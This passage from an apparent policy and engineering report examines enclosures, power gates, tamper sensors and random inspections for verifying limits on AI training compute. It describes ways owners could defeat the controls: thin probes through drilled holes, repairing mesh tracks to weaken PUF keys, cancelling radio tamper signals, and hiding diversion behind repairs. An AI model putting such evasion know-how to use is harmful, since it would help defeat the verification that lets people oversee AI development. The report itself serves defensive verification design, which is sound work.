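The owner could allow for failures by sealing in more accelerators than it needs. At a failure rate of 5 percent, a rack of 72 has a 99 percent chance of ending the year with at least 64 working, so an owner who wanted 10,000 working accelerators would have to buy about 11,250. At the H100 price used earlier, the spares would add about $39 million, or 12.5 percent, to the cost of the accelerators. That is well above the 5 percent total increase that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would accept under regulation. If a rack had to stay shut for three years, about 18 of its 72 accelerators would have to be spares.

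Ordinary data centers keep spares too, but they replenish them by repairing failed machines. In a sealed rack, a failed accelerator stays out of service until someone opens the rack. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, project that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cover GPU failures.

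Whether a spare can take over depends on the network. Petrie and Aarne note that this is simpler in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the chips form a grid. *Morphlux* (2025) reports that Google moves a job off a whole rack when one TPU in it fails. Salpekar and colleagues reduce the damage with software that divides a training job into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that a failure stops only one group. In their test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3.

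The other answer is to open enclosures while inspectors watch. Opening each of the 157 racks in the example once a year would mean about three openings a week. Opening each rack every three months would reduce the spares from eight to about four, but inspectors would have to attend about 600 openings a year. Each visit also takes the whole rack out of service. RDP warns that a spare tray held up in customs can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage, and a late inspector would have the same effect.

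Small enclosures make it easier to replace a dead chip, because a technician could swap one sealed assembly for another without opening either. But the owner might then have to discard an expensive chip over a fault that is cheap to fix, such as a broken regulator. If 4 percent of 10,000 H100s failed each year and half of those were repairable, the owner would throw away about $6.2 million worth of repairable accelerators a year, or 2 percent of the cluster's value. The owner could instead send them to a repair center that both sides supervise.

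Repairs also give the owner an excuse to remove accelerators. If 5 percent failed each year, 500 of 10,000 would leave their enclosures annually. If the owner could report working accelerators as broken, it would soon have enough for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to test each removed accelerator, then destroy it or keep it in custody. Petrie and Aarne call for maintenance rules that prevent owners from using repairs to disguise tampering.

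### Checking the hardware before sealing it

An enclosure would protect any bypass the owner had added before the first sealing, such as a hidden path around the gate or a small radio-controlled switch. This is mainly a problem for existing boards, which may have been in the owner's hands for years.

Inspectors could scan every accelerator board and take a random sample apart, much as Baker and colleagues propose for verification devices. They could compare X-ray images of each board with a reference that the manufacturer supplies and both sides have examined. They could also turn the gate off and test every conductor that crosses the wall, to confirm that none can power the chip. This test is much quicker if few conductors cross the wall.

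The accelerator needs less scrutiny than it would if it contained the lock, because it cannot compute without current, whatever its designers hid in the silicon. The gate and the receiver need a very thorough check, but they can be small and simple. To speed up inspection of the receiver's chip, inspectors could grind several copies down to different layers and scan them at the same time, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

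Large enclosures make sampling less efficient. In the earlier example, inspectors who opened 50 of 10,000 boards had a half-percent chance of missing all 1,000 altered ones. If the owner concentrated the altered boards in 14 of 139 racks, inspectors would have to check about 42 whole racks, holding about 3,000 accelerators, to have the same chance of missing them all.

New accelerators are easier to secure because the parties can seal them at the factory, before the owner receives them. Petrie and Aarne consider early sealing an advantage of package-sized enclosures. Every later stage in the supply chain gives someone another chance to divert parts before they are protected.

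### Finding chips that were never enclosed

The easiest way to evade an enclosure is to keep some accelerators outside it. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. Suppose a state has declared a million accelerators and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random by serial number, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will be missing. The owner could relabel other chips with the missing serial numbers, so each chip needs an identity that is hard to copy.

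This works only for chips on the register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so records that miss 1 percent of that year's production would leave out 15,000 to 20,000 chips. Many accelerators have also changed hands illegally, including the banned ones that Shenzhen's workshops repair. Baker and colleagues think states could trace many existing chips retroactively, but they regard those chips as a challenge for the whole approach.

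Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have to find the unregistered ones. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts, no more than a medium-sized factory, so a data center housing them could look like a factory in satellite images. Baker and colleagues treat such images only as supporting evidence, since a state can build underground or underwater. But building there requires specialist contractors, any of whom might reveal the site.

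## Detecting a breach and disabling the chip

A power gate is out of the owner's reach only while its enclosure is intact. The enclosure could shut off the power when it detects a breach, but an owner who has cut through the wall can connect another supply to the accelerator, and the chip will run as well as before. A useful response has to leave either evidence that the owner can't remove or damage that the owner can't repair.

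A tamper-evident enclosure works only against an owner who cheats secretly. If the owner might cheat openly, the parties need a tamper-responding enclosure, which senses a breach and acts at once. Petrie and Aarne conclude that guarantees about future use require an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before the owner can get past the controls. They expect tamper-evident enclosures to be faster and simpler to build, partly because these probably need no battery.

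The disabling also has to work on nearly every chip. At the rate used earlier, the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days:

H100s that would need a full year to reach the limit = 11,700 ÷ 365 = 32

To keep an owner with 10,000 H100s below the limit for a year, the enclosures would have to destroy 99.7 percent of the chips as the owner broke in. Destroying 68 percent would be enough to prevent a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would need 3,200 working chips to finish within a year. Tamper response is therefore much better at preventing very large training runs than at enforcing a low limit.

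### Conductive meshes

Most certified security modules sense a breach with a mesh of thin conductive tracks in the wall. A circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the tracks' resistance, which changes suddenly if a drill cuts one. The width of the tracks and the gaps between them determines the smallest hole that is certain to cut a track. If both are 0.1 millimeters wide, for example, any hole of 0.3 millimeters or more has to cut one.

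Immler, Obermaier and colleagues examine two commercial designs in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*. IBM's module, a plug-in card that stores cryptographic keys, is wrapped in a flexible film with four layers of tracks. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 0.3 millimeters apart. The track layout varies between devices, and an opaque resin hides the film and makes it hard to remove. Other sensors detect light inside the module.

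HP's module uses two rigid covers with tracks and gaps 1 millimeter wide. The tracks form a single loop with the same layout in every device, so an attacker could learn it from one module and apply it to the rest. Prying the covers apart releases the pressure on several electrical contacts, which also triggers the alarm.

Both designs protect small cards that produce little heat. IBM specifies its module for ambient temperatures of 10 to 35 degrees Celsius, a range that would be hard to maintain around a tray of accelerators giving off several kilowatts. Cooling pipes or air openings would also interrupt the mesh. A server would need a much larger mesh, too. One measuring 45 by 76 by 9 centimeters has about 0.9 square meters of surface, as much as 46 of the square covers that Immler and colleagues built.

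### Walls that generate a key

A wall can also produce a cryptographic key from its electrical properties. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences in the width and spacing of the mesh's tracks, so no two meshes are exactly alike. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, turns these differences into a secret number that even the manufacturer could not reproduce in a second mesh.

Immler and colleagues built a PUF from ordinary flexible circuit boards. Their earlier design, *B-TREPID* (2018), needed a custom manufacturing process. The newer cover works as follows:

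1. At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitance between the tracks at many points and derives a key from 128 values. It stores only the data needed to correct small errors later, not the key.
2. At every start-up, the circuit looks for broken or shorted tracks, measures the capacitances again and reconstructs the key.
3. The key unlocks the data that the enclosed device needs.
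4. While the device runs, the circuit keeps checking the cover so that it can erase the data if someone breaks in.

The cover needs no battery to detect drilling through the wall while the power is off. The drilling changes the capacitances, so the circuit produces the wrong key at the next start-up.

The researchers measured 115 covers and drilled through several of them. A hole 0.3 millimeters wide always cut at least two tracks, so the first check at start-up would have caught it. They turned that check off to see whether the key would survive. A single hole changed at least 23 of the 128 values and destroyed about 80 bits of the key, too many for an attacker to guess.

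Repairing the drilled tracks made the attack more successful. After the researchers drilled a 5-millimeter hole and reconnected the tracks, an attacker would have had to guess about 62 bits. An attacker with ten thousand accelerators, each testing a billion keys a second, could do that in less than a week but would have to repeat the search for every enclosure. After the researchers repaired a 0.3-millimeter hole, only 8 values had changed, which left about 28 bits to guess. An ordinary computer could search those quickly. In both cases, the changes were still large enough for the system to detect the attack. The researchers made the larger repair easier by fixing the inner tracks before they assembled the cover, which a real attacker could not do.

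They doubt one such small hole would be enough to steal data. A hole like this may be more useful against a power gate, because a thin probe can carry the few volts that hold a switch or regulator on. A gate designer should therefore bury those control points and not rely on the wall alone.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a dilemma in all such designs. The key has to survive normal changes in the environment but not an attack. The more error correction designers add to protect the key from heat, the more damage an attacker can do without destroying the key. Accelerators make the dilemma worse because their temperature changes with their workload.

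On existing accelerators, PUFs are a good source of evidence of a breach but a poor way to stop someone from using the chip. Even a perfect PUF protects only things that depend on its key, and these accelerators run without it. An owner who has opened the enclosure can therefore ignore the PUF and connect a new power supply. However, the owner could not hide the breach if the parties sent each enclosure a fresh random number every day, because only an intact enclosure can sign the number with the key derived from its wall. Inspectors could then examine any enclosure whose signature was missing or wrong.

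### Radio waves and moving meshes

A mesh has to cover the whole wall, but a few antennas can fill the interior with radio waves. In a closed metal case, the waves reflect off every surface, so the signal at the receiving antenna depends on everything inside. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a probe changes the signal.

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested this by having a robot lower needles through holes in two metal cases. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick at a depth of 16 millimeters. In a Dell server with its fans running and its processors alternating between idle and full load, it detected a 1-millimeter needle at a depth of 40 millimeters over ten days. To get the server result, they first recorded 300 normal readings and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. Readings with and without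 the needle still overlapped occasionally.

The antennas did not cover the whole server well, and the ten-day test used only 117 of the 170 positions the needle could reach. Places close to a metal wall are also hard to monitor. The researchers expect that the underside of the server's main board would be open to attack without a redesign of the system. That is a serious weakness for a power gate, because the underside of a board can give access to the same conductors as the top.

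Radio suits data centers because technicians can add it to existing machines, and inspectors can open the case for a repair, close it and record a new reference signal. A mesh sealed in resin usually doesn't survive being opened. Radio equipment can also be cheap. Staat and colleagues got satisfactory results with radio chips that cost less than $5 each, though these were less accurate than their laboratory instrument.

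In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues repeated the needle test in a desktop computer. Using the original system's 7-gigahertz-wide frequency band, they detected all 250 insertions. Regulators might not allow a device to use that much radio spectrum, so the researchers also tried a 20-megahertz band and missed 77 percent. Adding a panel of 64 small reflectors, each switchable between two states, helped, but how much depended heavily on the settings. At one frequency, they missed between 36 and 70 percent of the needles across different random settings.

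The experiment's alarm threshold was the largest deviation measured without a needle, chosen after the measurements were taken. This guaranteed no false alarms, so the experiment cannot show how many a deployed system would raise.

The reflectors also address an attack that the 2021 design ignored. An attacker who knows how a probe will change the signal could transmit a second signal to cancel the change. Staat and colleagues considered this practically impossible because a server's interior is so complex. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues point out that a determined attacker could build a copy of the server and measure it. An owner with thousands of identical servers could measure one of those instead. If the reflectors change at random, the attacker no longer knows what signal to imitate.

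The mesh can also be kept moving. In an inertial security module, a motor spins a cage carrying the mesh around the protected computer, and an accelerometer on the cage monitors its rotation. An attacker has to stop the cage before touching the mesh. A cage with a radius of 23 centimeters turning 500 times a minute moves at about 12 meters per second, and the accelerometer reads about 64 times the force of gravity. Slowing the cage by 10 percent would lower the reading to 52.

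The mesh can have gaps that let cooling air through because it sweeps past every point several times a second. But a cage of that size is the smallest that fits around the Dell server, and it would be as tall as five such servers. Cables and coolant pipes would have to enter along the axis, and worn bearings could cause false alarms. The design therefore suits a small module much better than a tray of accelerators.

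### Batteries and response time

A tamper-responding enclosure has to work when the data center's power is off. Otherwise the owner could cut the power and open the enclosure without triggering a response. A physical unclonable function (PUF) would reveal the damage at the next start-up, but without power it could not disable the chip during the attack.

Most designs therefore contain a battery, which causes other problems. Immler and colleagues report that manufacturers usually ship security modules by priority service, in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat or vibration in transit could set off the alarm. When the battery runs out, the module loses its keys and there is no longer any guarantee that it is intact.

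Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that a battery also limits sensing quality, because sensitive measurements need more power than a small battery can supply for years. A 3 ampere-hour battery could run a simple mesh monitor drawing 50 microamperes for almost seven years, but it could run a radio drawing 50 milliamperes for only 60 hours. They recommend more work on PUFs, though they acknowledge that battery-backed sensors can respond instantly.

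For a power gate, a dying battery has to count as a breach. Otherwise, the owner could wait for the battery to die and monitoring to stop, then open the enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a capacitor that holds enough energy to trigger the response when the battery is nearly empty. It also suggests putting a large battery outside the enclosure, where technicians can replace it, and a small one inside. The small battery would trigger the response only if the large one stayed disconnected for longer than maintenance should take.

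This has an unpleasant consequence for owners. An accelerator that sits forgotten in a warehouse would eventually destroy itself.

The response also has to finish before the owner can disconnect it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that active sensors can react within about a millisecond, while generating a key from a PUF may take seconds. The radio system would need about 2.5 seconds to reach a decision, because one reading took about 250 milliseconds and Staat and colleagues averaged ten. That is fast enough to detect careful drilling, but a tool that destroyed the antenna's cable in a fraction of a second might prevent the response. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest many separate sensors, each able to trigger the response by itself.

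### Ways to disable an accelerator

Security modules usually respond to a breach by erasing their keys, which works well when the attacker wants the keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes erasing all secrets on both the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs statements about compliance. But an owner who wants computing power doesn't need those secrets. Erasing them would disable the chip only if the chip could not start without them. Even then, as described earlier, one leaked copy of the necessary firmware could restore every chip.

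Physically damaging the chip is a more reliable way to disable it. One method uses antifuses, tiny elements that start out disconnected and conduct permanently after a high voltage is applied. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through an accelerator and make the chip work only while they remain in the right pattern. After a breach, the enclosure would permanently connect antifuses at random. Repairing so many points inside a modern chip would be nearly impossible, but the chipmaker has to include the antifuses from the start.

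Existing accelerators need something that a technician can add to the board. Petrie and Aarne consider capacitors a good option. A capacitor inside the enclosure would charge during normal operation and discharge into a sensitive part of the chip after a breach. Suppose the capacitors around the chip total 10 millifarads, as in the earlier example, and the gate has just cut the power. Connecting a 1-millifarad capacitor charged to 54 volts would give:

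voltage at the chip = 54 × 1 ÷ (1 + 10) = about 4.9 volts

That is six times the chip's normal voltage, and PMFault destroyed a server processor with less than twice its rated maximum. The real voltage would be lower, because the chip would drain some of the charge. Engineers would have to find out how large a capacitor each type of accelerator needs, and check that the surge destroys the processor and not just a cheap part that the owner could replace.

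No published test appears to show how reliably a breach response destroys an AI accelerator. To be 95 percent confident that a response destroys at least 99.7 percent of chips, the parties would have to trigger it on about 1,000 chips and have none survive. With new H100s, that would cost $31 million. They could save money by using chips with faulty memory or links, as long as the processor works well enough to show whether it survived.

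More experimental methods use heat or chemicals. Nanothermite is a thin layer of reactive particles that a small electrical pulse can ignite, but an owner might reasonably refuse to install 10,000 small incendiary devices in one building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also cites research on releasing acid onto the silicon and on materials that expand when heated and shatter the chip.

| Response | How the owner could still use the chip | Fits existing accelerators? | Cost of a false alarm |
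|---|---|---|---|
| Open the power gate | Connect another supply | Yes | Lost work until inspectors reset it |
| Erase the enclosure's keys | Connect another supply | Yes | An inspection and new keys |
| Erase firmware or keys that the chip needs | Obtain one leaked copy | Perhaps, with the chipmaker's help | An inspection and reloading |
| Burn antifuses | No practical way known | No | The chip |
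| Discharge a capacitor into the chip | Only if the processor survives | Probably | The chip and perhaps its board |
| Ignite nanothermite | Only if the processor survives | Unclear | The chip, and a risk of fire |

### False alarms and hostile triggers

When a power gate trips by mistake, the owner loses some work. A tamper response that triggers by mistake destroys hardware. Suppose each enclosure holds one accelerator and falsely triggers once in a million hours, the same rate assumed earlier for gates:

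H100s destroyed per year = 10,000 × 8,760 ÷ 1,000,000 = 88

Replacing the chips destroyed by false alarms would cost $2.7 million a year, a little under 1 percent of the cluster's value. If each enclosure held eight accelerators and failed at the same rate, there would be only 11 false alarms a year, but each would destroy eight chips, so the average loss would be the same.

Using many independent sensors makes this worse. If each enclosure had ten sensors with that failure rate and any one could trigger the response, the owner would lose about 880 accelerators a year, worth $27 million. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most false alarms, but an attacker who disabled all but one of the sensors could open the enclosure without triggering the response.

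The parties could match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single abnormal reading would cut the power and trigger an inspection, and only a severed mesh or several simultaneous alarms would destroy the chip. Owners would lose fewer chips to false alarms caused by heat, vibration or aging sensors. But this approach would also help an attacker who can keep each step of a break-in below the threshold for destruction.

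Accidents that affect a whole building are more dangerous than independent failures because a bad batch of batteries, an earthquake or a cooling fault could trigger thousands of enclosures at once. Losing 10,000 H100s would cost $310 million.

A rival might cause such an accident deliberately. Petrie and Aarne warn that states could build hidden weaknesses into the shared security hardware and use them to sabotage accelerators. The parties can reduce this risk by giving the disabling mechanism no outside connection through which a message could trigger it. But the sensors still react to their surroundings, so a rival who hacked the cooling plant might be able to heat the enclosures until their temperature sensors registered an attack.

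This makes tamper response much harder to accept than a lease. A country that fears war with another party to the treaty may prefer tamper-evident enclosures, perhaps partly because they cannot stop it from breaking the agreement openly.

### The record of certified security modules

Banks and cloud companies have used tamper-responding modules for decades to protect cryptographic keys. The US government's FIPS 140 standard rates these modules on four levels. From level 3 upward, a module has to detect a physical attack and erase its secrets. Staat and colleagues describe a level 3 module from Amazon's cloud that has a hard metal case and a switch under a removable cover. IBM's level 4 module has a mesh around the whole device as well as voltage and temperature sensors.

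A high rating does not guarantee a fine mesh. HP's module has 1-millimeter tracks and received both level 3 and level 4 certificates. The only apparent difference Immler and colleagues found is that the level 4 version also erases its secrets when the temperature leaves a set range.

According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices had a level 4 rating in April 2025, all from IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them. Researchers extracted a key from an older IBM module, the 4758, by exploiting a flaw in the commands its software accepted, without having to open the enclosure. Staat and colleagues note that an analysis of the same module found good protection against physical attacks.

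This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the modules would hold up against a hostile state, since an intelligence agency that had learned to open them would keep the method secret. The manufacturers also publish little about how their sensors work. Under a treaty, both sides would have to examine the design, so the owner could build copies of the enclosure around worthless boards and practice opening them for years. Varying the mesh from one enclosure to the next would make that practice less useful, though the owner would still learn the general method.

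Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost. That cost matters more than whether a state can defeat a single enclosure. If one team could safely open one eight-accelerator enclosure a day, it would free 32 H100s in four days, and running those for a year would reach the draft treaty's limit. A hundred such teams would free 800 a day, and the owner would reach the limit in five to six days.

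*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* notes that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to study and alter chips are getting cheaper, and that researchers have not yet extensively tested existing tamper protection with the kinds of chips used to train AI.

New security rules for AI data centers may bring funding for some of the missing work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware, and for shielded racks around the most sensitive systems. Such a metal rack would be a good place for a radio sensor. But the standard is designed to keep out thieves rather than the hardware's owner.

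### Seals and random inspections

Tamper-evident enclosures are easier to make effective, because inspectors need to find only one breach to catch the owner. The simplest version is a seal, such as a wire loop or a film with a pattern that is hard to copy. Inspectors record the pattern when they close the enclosure and check the seal against that record on later visits.

Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. They say attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

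Inspectors don't have to check every enclosure. If they choose at random:

chance of finding a breach = 1 − (1 − share opened × chance of noticing)^number of checks

Suppose the owner has opened 100 of 10,000 enclosures and inspectors check 300. If they recognize every opened enclosure they check, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognize only half, the chance falls to about 78 percent, and they would need to check about 600 enclosures to get back to 95 percent.

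| Enclosures opened, out of 10,000 | Inspectors notice every breach | They notice half | They notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The computing power an owner gains by opening 100 enclosures depends on how many chips each one holds. With one H100 in each, the owner needs about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP. With eight, it takes about 15 days, and with 72, less than two days. Smaller enclosures therefore give inspectors more time, and the owner has to break into more of them to get the same number of chips.

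Seals can produce false alarms against honest owners. If 1 percent of intact seals look damaged because of heat, dust or careless handling, a check of 300 enclosures has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one apparent breach. Inspectors would need a second test, such as an X-ray of the board, before they accused anyone.

The 78 percent figure assumes that inspectors overlook breaches independently, for example because they are tired or the light is poor. But a skilled owner may find a way to open and reclose enclosures without leaving a visible trace. If there is a 50 percent chance that the owner has such a method, and inspectors would otherwise notice every breach, then 300 checks have about a 48 percent chance of finding one. Checking all 10,000 enclosures would raise the chance only to 50 percent.

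Combining different kinds of evidence helps more than adding checks of the same kind, because the owner would have to defeat the seal, the cameras and the daily signature from the enclosure's wall all at once. Inspectors could take a few enclosures to a laboratory and cut them open, since a repair that passes a quick look in a data hall may be obvious under a microscope.
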